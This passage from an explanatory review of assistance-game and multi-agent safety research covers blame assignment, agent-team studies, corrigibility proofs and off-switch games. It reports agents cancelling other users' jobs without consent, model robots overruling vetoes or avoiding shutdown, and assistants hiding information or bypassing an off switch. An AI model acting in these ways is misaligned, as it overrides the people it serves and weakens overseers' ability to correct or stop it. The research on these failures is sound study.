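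Giving each robot its own impact penalty may not help. Suppose two loaded robots are enough to block the corridor, and three are in it. If any one had stayed out, the other two would still have blocked it. So if each robot's penalty compares the outcome with what would have happened without that robot, all three penalties are zero.

### Dividing a joint penalty

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, propose a way to divide the blame. In their model, each robot's movements and task reward depend only on what it does itself, so it can plan its task alone. The robots are linked only by a joint penalty, R_N, which depends on what they are all doing. The method has four steps:

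1. Each robot finds the best policy for its own task and ignores side effects.
2. A central monitor computes the joint penalty that these policies incur together.
3. If the penalty is above a set tolerance, a second component divides it among the robots.
4. Each robot plans again, with its share of the penalty as a second objective.

A robot's task takes strict priority over avoiding side effects. When the robot replans, it finds the actions that are best for its task, or within a set allowance of the best, and picks the one with the smallest penalty. With no allowance, it will take the corridor to save a single step, however many people it holds up. Rustagi and Saisubramanian limit the method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, and putting the task first would be hard to defend for anything worse.

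A robot's share depends on how far it could have reduced the joint penalty while the others carried on as before. Let mᵢ be the lowest joint penalty that robot i could have achieved by changing only what it controls and what matters for the side effect, such as the size of the shelf it is carrying. Let R* be the largest possible joint penalty. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rule is

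bᵢ = ½ · (R* + R_N − mᵢ)

Bᵢ = R_N · bᵢ / Σ bⱼ

where Bᵢ is the robot's share and the sum runs over all the robots.

Suppose two robots incur a joint penalty of 10, which is also the maximum. The first could have cut it to 2, so its b is ½ · (10 + 8) = 9. The second could have cut it only to 8, so its b is ½ · (10 + 2) = 6. The first robot's share is 10 · 9/15 = 6 and the second's is 10 · 6/15 = 4.

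If the shares were proportional to the reductions each robot could have made, they would be 8 and 2. The R* term brings them closer, which helps in the blocked corridor. None of the three loaded robots could have cleared it alone, so each has a b of 5 and receives a third of the penalty instead of none. All three then have a reason to look for another route. But a fourth robot carrying nothing in the corridor would also have a b of 5, so it would receive the same penalty as each robot blocking the way.

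Every rule of this kind has some such fault. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that no rule can always do all of the following:

- assign exactly the total blame;
- treat agents that contributed equally in the same way;
- assign no blame to an agent that contributed nothing;
- never assign an agent more blame for performing better.

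The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over all the groups it could belong to. It meets the first three conditions, so it would give the empty robot no share of the penalty, but it can penalise an agent for improving. It is also slow to compute exactly, because 25 robots can form more than 33 million groups. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's rule needs much less computation, but one trade-off is that it gives the empty robot a share.

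### Coral, kitchens and corridors

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in three simulated grid worlds, each with five layouts. In one, underwater robots carrying chemical samples could damage coral if several came near it together. In another, kitchen robots could spoil food by carrying it past rubbish bins. The third was a warehouse with narrow corridors.

With 25 robots, the joint penalty fell as more of them replanned, starting with those that had the largest shares of it. In the coral and warehouse worlds, it levelled off once half the robots had replanned. This is useful for a large fleet, where updating every robot may be impractical.

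Replanning can also cause new damage that the original shares don't cover. If all the robots leave the blocked corridor for the same alternative, they may block that one instead. The researchers therefore trained a model to predict each robot's share in situations the original policies never reached. The versions with this model had the lowest penalties in all three worlds. Computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots, up to 100.

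One baseline was a difference reward, a standard method that measures how much the outcome would change if one agent were absent or acted differently. In the kitchen and the warehouse, it did no better than ignoring side effects. This may be partly because the researchers' version compares the current penalty with the worst of a robot's alternatives, not the best. They show the simulated penalties only in graphs.

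A later version of the work, *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, adds a test with two real robots carrying boxes. The researchers compared blame assignment with three alternatives: ignoring side effects, the difference reward, and an adapted form of the considerate rewards described earlier. They report that blame assignment was effective. However, one robot could incur the penalty alone by carrying a box over a marked spot, so the test was not limited to damage that requires two robots.

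The method's strongest assumption is that the monitor already has information about which joint effects are bad and how bad they are. Designers can supply this information, or the monitor can learn it from people's feedback. If neither source shows that workers use the corridor, the joint penalty is zero and there is nothing to divide among the agents. The method therefore needs the kind of information that CIRL is meant to obtain.

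### One agent each, or one for everyone?

A warehouse owner can put all the robots under one monitor. People who send their own agents into a shared workspace usually can't. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared three arrangements for such people. In the first, a single coordinator served everyone. In the others, each person had their own agent, and the agents either could or could not message each other. The researchers ran up to five language models on 77 scenarios, usually 20 times for each arrangement. The scenarios came from four settings:

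- **Computing budget:** Agents for 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- **Merge queue:** Four software changes compete for one or two test machines before a release deadline.
- **Clinic:** The calendar is full, so an urgent patient can get an appointment only if somebody moves a routine patient and rebooks them.
- **Group bookings:** Agents fill a shared food order or book a trip, and one person has a specific request, such as eating early because of medication.

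The coordinator did better in every setting. The table shows the results for two Claude models, with messaging allowed between the separate agents.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merge queue: value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
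| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and routine patient rebooked | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the group bookings, the coordinator honoured the specific request about twice as often as separate agents did.

Agents sharing a computing budget can do damage by doing nothing. In one scenario, Nadia needs test results for a launch review on Monday, while Rosa's jobs can wait until Friday. Their jobs and those of two colleagues need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically, so unless an agent stops the less urgent ones, they use up tokens that Nadia's jobs need. This is a negative externality, and larger teams were less likely to deal with it. The share of agents that acted at least once fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. Larger teams' lower scores were associated with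 fewer agents acting, later starts and, especially, more tokens spent on jobs that never finished.

The GPT and Qwen agents had the opposite fault. They cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A score based on total value can therefore favour an agent that overrides people. A veto is meant to address the same problem when one agent serves several people.

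In the other settings, agents often had the information they needed but failed to use it. When Opus 5's agents failed an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts in 80% of cases. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had been sent the specific request in 94–99% of runs, but the message reached its working context in time in only 47–67%. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages made 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeed, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged. Letting only a lead agent check out made 47% succeed, about the same as rerunning them.

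The clinic's teams improved most when the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5. Both figures are higher than the coordinators' scores, but the coordinators had worked without these instructions.

The gap between a coordinator and a team has several possible causes, and the main comparison changes all of them at once. A coordinator sees every request, controls every action and tries to do its best for everyone, whereas each agent in a team starts with one person's request and acts for that person. Claude models judged whether agents had consent to interfere, and the researchers did not check those judgements against people's.

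### When everyone leaves safety to someone else

Teams can also do harm when all their agents have the same goal. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single models on 12 tasks and found that the teams behaved less ethically. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then looked for the cause in their paper *Aligning AI Teams*.

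In the main task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions said to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient. The agents had to choose between these goals because they couldn't meet both. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14, which would miss at least half the cases.

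The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. They then tried several changes to the team. A group chat let all nine talk to each other. A safety document, written by the manager, set out what the whole system had to achieve. A safety lead was a programmer who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could edit any file. The table shows, in percentage points, how much larger a share of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team did.

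| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +60 | +54 | +54 | +79 | +84 |
| Opus 4.7 | +36 | +16 | +16 | +23 | +29 |
| Opus 4.6 | +35 | −3 | +7 | +38 | +36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | 0 | +5 | +16 | +19 |
| Opus 4.1 | +5 | +6 | +11 | −1 | +11 |

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which individuals who would prevent a harm on their own fail to do so in a group. A programmer in the team could finish one module without running the whole program, and one who saw that the program was missing patients could assume that fixing it was someone else's job. The researchers used a model to check the transcripts for whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Averaged over the five models, the share of cases caught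 was 24 points higher for a single agent than for a team. Among runs that matched on these three behaviours, the difference was only 4 points.

The safety lead seems to have worked by restoring these behaviours. Its advantage over the ordinary team fell from 26 points to 6 after the same adjustment, while the document's advantage barely changed, from 15 points to 14. The document did not lead to more testing, and the researchers infer that it made the programmers more cautious in their own modules. This would explain why the document and the lead worked best together.

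The group chat gave agents a way to raise problems but did not make anyone responsible for looking for them. Mythos Preview agents started testing and fixing anyway, and the chat nearly closed the gap, but it did not help with Opus 4.6. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably close the gap either. Nor did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety. Unlike these measures, the lead's instructions gave the job to one agent.

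The evidence is weaker in a second task, where agents built a news recommender and had to balance page views against misinformation. The lead alone improved the safety score by less than 2 points on average, compared with 4 for the chat, 5 for the document and 9 for the document and lead together. Testing, noticing and fixing did not explain a significant part of any of these gains. Even in the sepsis task, the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so the adjusted figures do not prove that the behaviours caused the improvement. All the models were from the Claude family.

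A higher score in the sepsis task is not always better, because a program can catch every case by treating everybody. Mythos Preview's teams with a safety lead caught more cases than a single agent did, presumably by treating more patients and going further over budget. The instructions named the harm to avoid, so a missed patient is not a negative side effect in the strict sense. A harm that nobody had mentioned would probably be even easier for a team to overlook.

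### Shared rewards, visible goals and assigned responsibility

A shared reward removes an agent's motive to put its own user ahead of others, but the sepsis teams show that a common goal is not enough. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents had to divide up the steps of a project and were instructed to consider the interest of the whole system. They still put off claiming the unattractive steps, although they knew the project would fail if it was unfinished after five rounds. In both studies, the researchers only described the common goal in the instructions. They did not train the agents on a shared reward or compute the best joint policy, as CIRL does, so neither result counts against CIRL.

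Making goals visible has mixed effects. Paliskara and colleagues compared teams that differed only in whether the agents could message each other. With Opus 5, messaging raised the score for the computing budget from 7% to 30% but lowered the clinic's success rate from 81% to 70%. The clinic's agents could already share information through patient notes. These agents could state their users' wishes in words, though, and none of the experiments tested whether agents do less joint damage when their actions make their goals clear. In the warehouse, robots could still block the corridor even if every robot's destination were obvious.

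The merge queue comes closest to separating shared information from assigned responsibility. These are the results for its hardest scenario, with one test machine, as a share of the best possible value:

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | 65% | 55% |
| Separate agents and a lead without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Separate agents, all told the priority order | 97% | 67% |
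| The same, and the lowest priority must stand down | 83% | 95% |
| Separate agents and a lead, all told the order | 45% | 67% |
| The same, and the lead drops the lowest priority | 95% | 96% |

Appointing a lead but giving it no guidance made both teams worse. Opus 5's agents needed only to know which changes mattered most, while Sonnet 5's also needed a rule about who should give way. Most of the results with a priority order come from four or five runs, so the differences between those rows are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that a lead helps only if it knows what to prioritise and acts on it. In the computing-budget setting, every version of a lead improved the team's score, but the researchers had told each lead to spend the budget where it would do the most good.

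Agents can also benefit from an assignment that gives none of them authority. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) studied groups of nine agents that all saw the same record and had up to eight jobs to complete. In some groups, each agent received a different number, and in others all nine received the same one. Both conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in how these were distributed among groups. With different numbers, groups running a model called Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 5.12 when they shared a number and 6.00 when they had none. Gemini improved by a similar amount, but Haiku made the same choice in every condition. Different numbers therefore helped the Sol and Gemini agents without giving them more information about the task.

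Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces may have no lead and no agreed instructions. One company can appoint a lead for its own robots, but sixteen people who send their agents to the same booking site may have nobody who can appoint one. The site's operator could still make every agent read its messages before paying.

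## When does learning from people fail to prevent damage?

The agents in the last section often had the information they needed and failed to use it. A robot can also use its information as well as possible and still do damage, because it has learned something false about its owner or because its owner has no way to correct it. This can happen with one robot, one person and no conflict between them.

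### A reward the robot never considered

No demonstration can teach a robot a reward that its prior leaves out, and the same omission makes it ignore corrections. In the earlier shortcut example, a robot that assigns harm a 10% probability treats a veto as evidence of harm, but one that assigns it zero probability has to treat the veto as a mistake. It will therefore overrule that veto and the next one.

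In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied how such gaps affect obedience. In their model, a person orders an action at each step, and the robot uses the orders as evidence about θ but chooses its own action. They proved that the best robot with a correct model gets at least as much reward on average as one that follows every order, and that it gets more by sometimes disobeying if the person sometimes makes mistakes.

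A robot's disobedience is harmful when its model of the owner's reward leaves something out. Suppose the robot can leave a window shut, half open or fully open, and it assumes the owner's reward is some constant times how far the window is open. If the constant is positive, fully open is best, and if it is negative, shut is best. The robot therefore treats an order to leave the window half open as a mistake, however often the owner repeats it. If the model included a second feature, such as how far the window is from half open, the robot could find a reward that explains the order.

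In simulations with ten options at each step, robots whose models were missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than a robot with the correct model, and still eventually gained the full benefit of acting for themselves. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features. This helps only up to a point, because too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, as the off-switch simulations showed.

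Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. During a trial period, the robot follows every order and checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order had been its only evidence. A robot that has the right features and picks the θ that best explains the order will almost always pass this check. A robot that often fails should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, the test improved results for robots with missing features and did not worsen results for the others.

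Carey (2017) pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the test can miss errors elsewhere in the robot's model. To adapt Carey's example, suppose the model has a single entry, "cross the room", for both carrying a box around the vase and carrying it through the vase. The robot's owner always goes around. The robot correctly predicts "cross the room" every time, so it passes the test, and then it walks through the vase.

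Carey's main example is a programmer's sign error. A robot can choose a safe plan worth 1 point or a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot in ten, the programmer has mistakenly written 2 + 52θ. That robot always picks the risky plan, and learning that θ is 1 only raises its estimate of the plan's value from 28 (the average of 2 and 54) to 54. In 5% of all cases, the robot has this error and θ is 1, so it loses 50 points, which lowers the overall average by 2.5 points. No other case is worth more than 2 points, so the average result is negative whatever the person does.

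Carey then tried adding an off switch that works partway through the risky plan:

| Design | What the faulty robot does when told to stop | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores it | Negative |
| The switch always works | Stops | 0.9 |
| The switch always works, but the robot can avoid the place where it operates | Avoids that place | Negative |
| The robot earns a large reward for shutting down | Stops, but so does a robot with no fault | 0 |
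| The robot earns as much for shutting down as for carrying on | Stops if avoiding the switch costs it a little, avoids the switch if that gains it a little | Positive or negative |

The earlier theorems about vetoes don't rule this out, because they assume that the robot's belief about θ and its reward formula are correct. Carey chose the one-in-ten error rate for illustration, so the example shows that the failure is possible, not that it is likely. As a remedy, Carey proposed a small shutdown module that overrides everything else and is simple enough to verify. The robot would also need a slight incentive to keep the module, which would have to persist even if the robot's reward function, prior or list of actions were wrong. Carey thought such a system was feasible but did not build one.

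*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a cost to an agent whatever its goal. It accepts that an agent with well-founded uncertainty and a correct model of people would want to preserve their ability to correct it, and calls this the strongest reply to its argument. But it cites Carey's result as a reason to think the reply is fragile.

### When the robot has finished learning

Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. In the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure of its goal is corrigible because it gains from a person's decisions. As it learns, that gain shrinks, and it should tolerate fewer human mistakes, as the shortcut example showed. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) concludes more generally that a robot will always defer to a fully rational person,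 but will stay under the supervision of an imperfect one only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what they want.

The essay *updated deference*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that a robot that expects to learn later what people want has a reason to resist being switched off now. Suppose a robot thinks its makers want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to switch it off, which leaves red paperclips and yellow staples as the possible goals. If the robot guesses between them, it achieves half of what is possible on average. If people left to themselves would achieve 80%, the robot should let them switch it off rather than guess. But it could achieve nearly 100% by avoiding being switched off until it finds out which goal is right.

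A robot that is unsure what its makers want can plan to learn which of its theories about their goal fits best, then pursue that goal. If one of the theories is right, this plan is also best for the makers. If they want something that none of the theories describes, the robot will learn which wrong goal fits best and pursue it. This is called the problem of "fully updated deference".

Making the goal impossible to learn doesn't solve the problem. If the robot learns nothing from people's behaviour because that behaviour does about equally well under every remaining theory of what they want, the robot can probably find something that does better under all of them. If no observation could ever show which theory is right, the robot will eventually treat the average of the theories as a fixed goal.

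Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the objection in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell, a co-author of the original CIRL paper, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised the objection.

Russell replied that a robot could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. With a broad prior, that should never happen. Even if the prior left out people's exact goal, it might include one that would give them 99.9% of what they want, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. Russell also pointed out that "keep observing" is itself a plan that people may want to stop, for example if the robot is blocking a railway line. Unless the robot is sure they would allow it to continue, the off-switch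 result applies and the robot should let them decide.

Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It then maximises the average over the remaining possibilities. Yudkowsky expects that average to be far from what people value under any learning rule that anyone can currently write down. A machine with the right rule would need no correction, but it still wouldn't accept any, so an error in the rule would be permanent.

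In a footnote to the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise a related defence, that nobody needs an off switch for a robot that knows exactly what its owner wants. Yudkowsky would agree if the robot really did know. The disagreement is over whether a robot could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct, as happens in Carey's example.

Broad priors work well against errors in how much people value things the designer thought of, but less well against side effects. Russell's 99.9% refers to how well people would fare, not to how closely the robot's reward resembles theirs. A robot whose reward matched its owner's in every respect except the vase would still break the vase to save a hundredth of a step. If the reward left out people's health instead, that small omission could cause an enormous loss.

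Another response is to stop relying on uncertainty to make an agent corrigible. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet five standard criteria for corrigibility throughout a class of environments in which the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. It proposes using several rewards, ranked in strict order of priority, so that the safety rewards rule out some actions before the agent considers its task. (The blame-assignment method described earlier uses the opposite order.) Designers would still have to specify correctly what counts as resisting shutdown, but that is a smaller job than specifying everything people value.

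### A correction that doesn't get through

A robot's owner may be unable to correct it even when it is still learning and the right goal is among the goals it considers. Lazarski and Fisac found this in the block-building task described earlier, where a literal robot built the wrong shape if it gave the right one less than a one-in-three chance.

The owner and the robot each have one block left to place. The owner wants a shape that needs both blocks at the side, while the other possible shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns a point, and each misplaced block loses one. The robot gives the owner's shape a 25% chance.

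The owner's most informative move is to put a block at the side. Somebody building the owner's shape alone would always do this, and somebody building the rival shape would do it half the time, because either block can go first. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief in the owner's shape becomes

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 · ½) = 0.4

The robot expects 0.4 · 2 = 0.8 points from putting a second block at the side and 0.6 · 2 = 1.2 points from putting a block on top, so it puts its block on top and completes the rival shape. If the owner puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that the owner wants the rival shape and completes it with a block at the side. This calculation already assumes a perfectly rational owner.

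A pragmatic robot reads the move differently. It imagines an owner who expects to work with a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes, and asks which move would serve that owner best. With the literal robot's noise set at β = 1, the two moves have these expected values:

| The owner wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Both blocks at the side | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| One at the side, one on top | 1.20 | 1.76 |

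An owner who wanted the rival shape would put the block on top, because the literal robot would then be less likely to make a mistake. A block at the side therefore shows which shape the owner wants, and the pragmatic robot's belief in that shape rises from 25% to 100%. The robot adds the second block at the side. The same reasoning works from any starting belief above zero.

The signal exists only because the imagined literal robot makes mistakes. If the imagined robot never made any, an owner who wanted the rival shape would score two points with either move, and a block at the side would again be ambiguous. If the imagined robot were ten times as consistent (β = 10), the gap between 1.20 and 1.76 would shrink to about 0.04 points, and the owner would need to choose very precisely for the robot to rely on the signal.

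The owner also has to be fairly rational. When the owner's β is 1, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the right shape to only about 40%, and the robot still builds the wrong one. That belief rises to about 55% at β = 2 and about 86% at β = 5. The block task also meets the other conditions of the general guarantee described earlier. In a task where one move is the best signal for several goals, that move can only narrow down the possible goals.

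Some researchers doubt that pragmatic robots are useful, since people may not be signalling. In the block task, suppose the robot's initial odds are right and owners choose their moves as if they were working alone. The literal robot builds the wrong shape whenever the owner wants the less likely one, which is 25% of the time. The pragmatic robot is wrong 37.5% of the time, because half of the people who want the more likely shape start at the side. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, so they have more control over the outcome. An owner who gets the wrong shape from it can start with the top block next time. An owner who wants both blocks at the side can't correct the literal robot by changing the first move, so the pragmatic robot is easier to correct even where it is wrong more often.

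### Values or mistakes?

All these robots rely on a model of how people choose, and if that model is wrong, they can mistake an accident for a preference. Suppose an owner who cares about the vase is distracted and walks straight through it. A robot that started with even odds and assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 now gives only a 0.04% chance that the owner cares about the vase. With β = 0.2, it gives 22%. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a robot cannot learn how error-prone its owner is from behaviour alone.

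They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and error. A robot that knows the policy π has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. For any reward function there is a planner that fits, because the planner could ignore the reward and produce π regardless. The following all predict a person's behaviour perfectly:

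- The person wants nothing and acts out of pure habit.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do at every moment, and always makes the worst choice.

In ordinary IRL, a robot can resolve much of the ambiguity by watching a rational person in more environments. This doesn't work if the robot doesn't know how rational the person is, because the ambiguity provably remains even when the robot can predict everything the person will ever do. Asking the person doesn't help either, since an answer is also behaviour. Whatever policy the robot adopts, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function consistent with the evidence.

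When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The three explanations above are all close to the shortest possible, because each takes little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. "She dislikes broken vases and usually avoids what she dislikes" is about as simple as "she likes broken vases and usually avoids what she likes".

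The explanation we would accept is probably longer, though the argument for this is informal. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of that bias for each product, along with every other bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds when somebody argues with them. The proofs also depend on the programming language used to measure length, although any language that makes a few basic operations easy will do.

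Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and when others have made mistakes, and these judgments often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that did not come from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. One might be that people are usually better than random at getting what they want. A designer can build such assumptions into the robot and let it learn the rest. Noisy rationality is already such an assumption, and the Google Maps model described earlier shows that a similar approach can be good enough for choosing routes. It is less clear whether this approach would be good enough for rare accidents, where a single mistake can outweigh everything else the robot has seen.

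*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which reward function a person has, but not about whether they have one at all. If, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, some of a person's values cannot be weighed against each other, no θ is correct. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* responds to this kind of difficulty by dropping the assumption that a person can rank every pair of options, and extends its results on deference to cover people who cannot.

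### Damage that people don't see

CIRL assumes that both players see the whole state of the world. In practice, an agent may delete a file on a remote server while its user sees only a summary. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) allows each player to see only part of the state and examines whether an assistant that shares the user's goal would ever hide information. The paper defines an action as interfering with observation if another action would have had the same effects and given the user strictly more information.

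In the simplest case, the assistant has a reason to reveal bad news. Suppose it has to install software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation fails half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains one point if the software is installed and loses two if it isn't. Without a log, the user's best choice is not to run the experiment, which earns nothing. If the assistant turns logging on, the user runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and earns 0.5 points on average. More generally, an assistant that knows only what the user knows never needs to interfere.

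This is an advantage over reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for what people approve of. Earlier research cited by Emmons and colleagues found that such training can give a model an incentive to hide error messages. A model trained this way can earn approval by hiding the pieces of a broken vase from the user, but hiding them gains nothing for an assistant whose reward depends on the vase itself.

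However, an assistant with the right goal may still hide information if it has no other way to communicate something it knows. In one example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the user's other software. The best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. If the user knows that it does this, the shorter list is more informative than the full one. If the assistant could send a message explaining which versions work, it wouldn't need to hide any.

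An assistant may also hide information to find out what a user prefers. Suppose it will later have to choose between two types of computer for the user, but only one type is available now. If it makes one of the available machines look like the other type, the user's choice between the machines reveals which type they prefer. The assistant doesn't need to do this if the user can tell it their preference directly.

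Finally, the assistant may hide details to simplify a decision for someone who makes mistakes. A user has to choose between two command options, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7 points. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better option, which the user then values at its average of 4 points. A noisily rational user with β = 1 chooses correctly 98% of the time with the summary and earns 3.93 points on average. With the manual, the user almost never errs when the better option is worth 7 points but errs 27% of the time when it is worth 1, and earns 3.86 points on average. Hiding the details therefore gains only about 0.07 points, and this result depends on the model of human error.

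In simulations of a user choosing among five products, the assistant had no reason to hide products when it had no private information. It had more reason to hide them as it learned more that the user didn't know. When the user chose almost at random, the best assistant hid every product but one, in effect making the choice for the user. Emmons and colleagues did not test this with people.

Hidden information also changes the off-switch game. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has code to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero:

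| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 point. Under the best policy, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 points. The assistant therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant shares the user's goal. By asking only about modern code, the assistant also tells the user which kind of code it has.

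Giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. If the user sees the full number, the assistant asks about one type of code and runs the other immediately, because this raises the average score from 7/6 to 4/3 points. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which letting the assistant send one extra message changes it from always asking to almost never asking.

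These policies earn the most reward, but people could still have reason to object to them because, as Garber and colleagues argue, the reward in such a game may not capture everything a person wants. A user might not be able to tell an assistant that bypasses them for a good reason from one with a missing feature or a sign error.

The best remedy is for the assistant to tell the user everything relevant that it knows. In the file example, one word about the type of code would be enough. The user would then run only compatible code, and the average would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2 points if the assistant asked every time. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without losing reward if it can communicate everything it has observed. But their proof assumes that asking carries no penalty and that the user is rational. Emmons and colleagues warn that messages take time and effort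 to read, and that people and assistants will sometimes misunderstand each other. A full log of an agent's commands would meet the theorem's condition on communication, but it wouldn't help a user stop the agent if the user couldn't tell from the log that a command had deleted the wrong folder.

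## Can these methods work in large environments and language-model agents?

Most of the games described so far have only a few actions and a few possible values of θ, so a computer can solve them exactly. A useful assistant would have thousands of actions and might serve any of an enormous number of goals. Assistance games become hard to solve long before they reach that size, because the planner has to choose a human action for every possible θ.

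Malik and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cooking game. Every turn, a human and a robot each add one ingredient or wait, and they score a point only if they make the dish the human wants. With two ingredients, each player has three options, so each extra recipe triples the number of combinations the planner must compare.

### Working out the human's reply

Malik and colleagues removed the exponential part by using the fact that the human knows θ and everything the robot knows. Suppose the planner is considering a plan in which the robot adds bread now, then adds tomatoes if the human does and meat otherwise. Given that plan, a human who wants soup can pick the best of the three options, and so can a human who wants a sandwich. The planner can therefore work out each choice separately. With ten recipes, it needs 30 checks (three options for each recipe) instead of one for each of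 the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules the human could follow.

The calculation works backwards from the end of the game. Let σ be a plan in which the robot takes action a^R now and follows plan v(a^H) after seeing the human do a^H. The value of σ in hidden state s, which includes θ, is

V_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a^H of Σ T(s, a^H, a^R, s′) · V_v(a^H)(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The maximum is the human's best reply, so the planner only has to choose among the robot's actions. Malik and colleagues prove that this still finds an optimal policy pair. For a human who makes mistakes, they replace the maximum with an average over what the human might do, weighted by the probability of each action.

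| Possible recipes | Standard planner | New planner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

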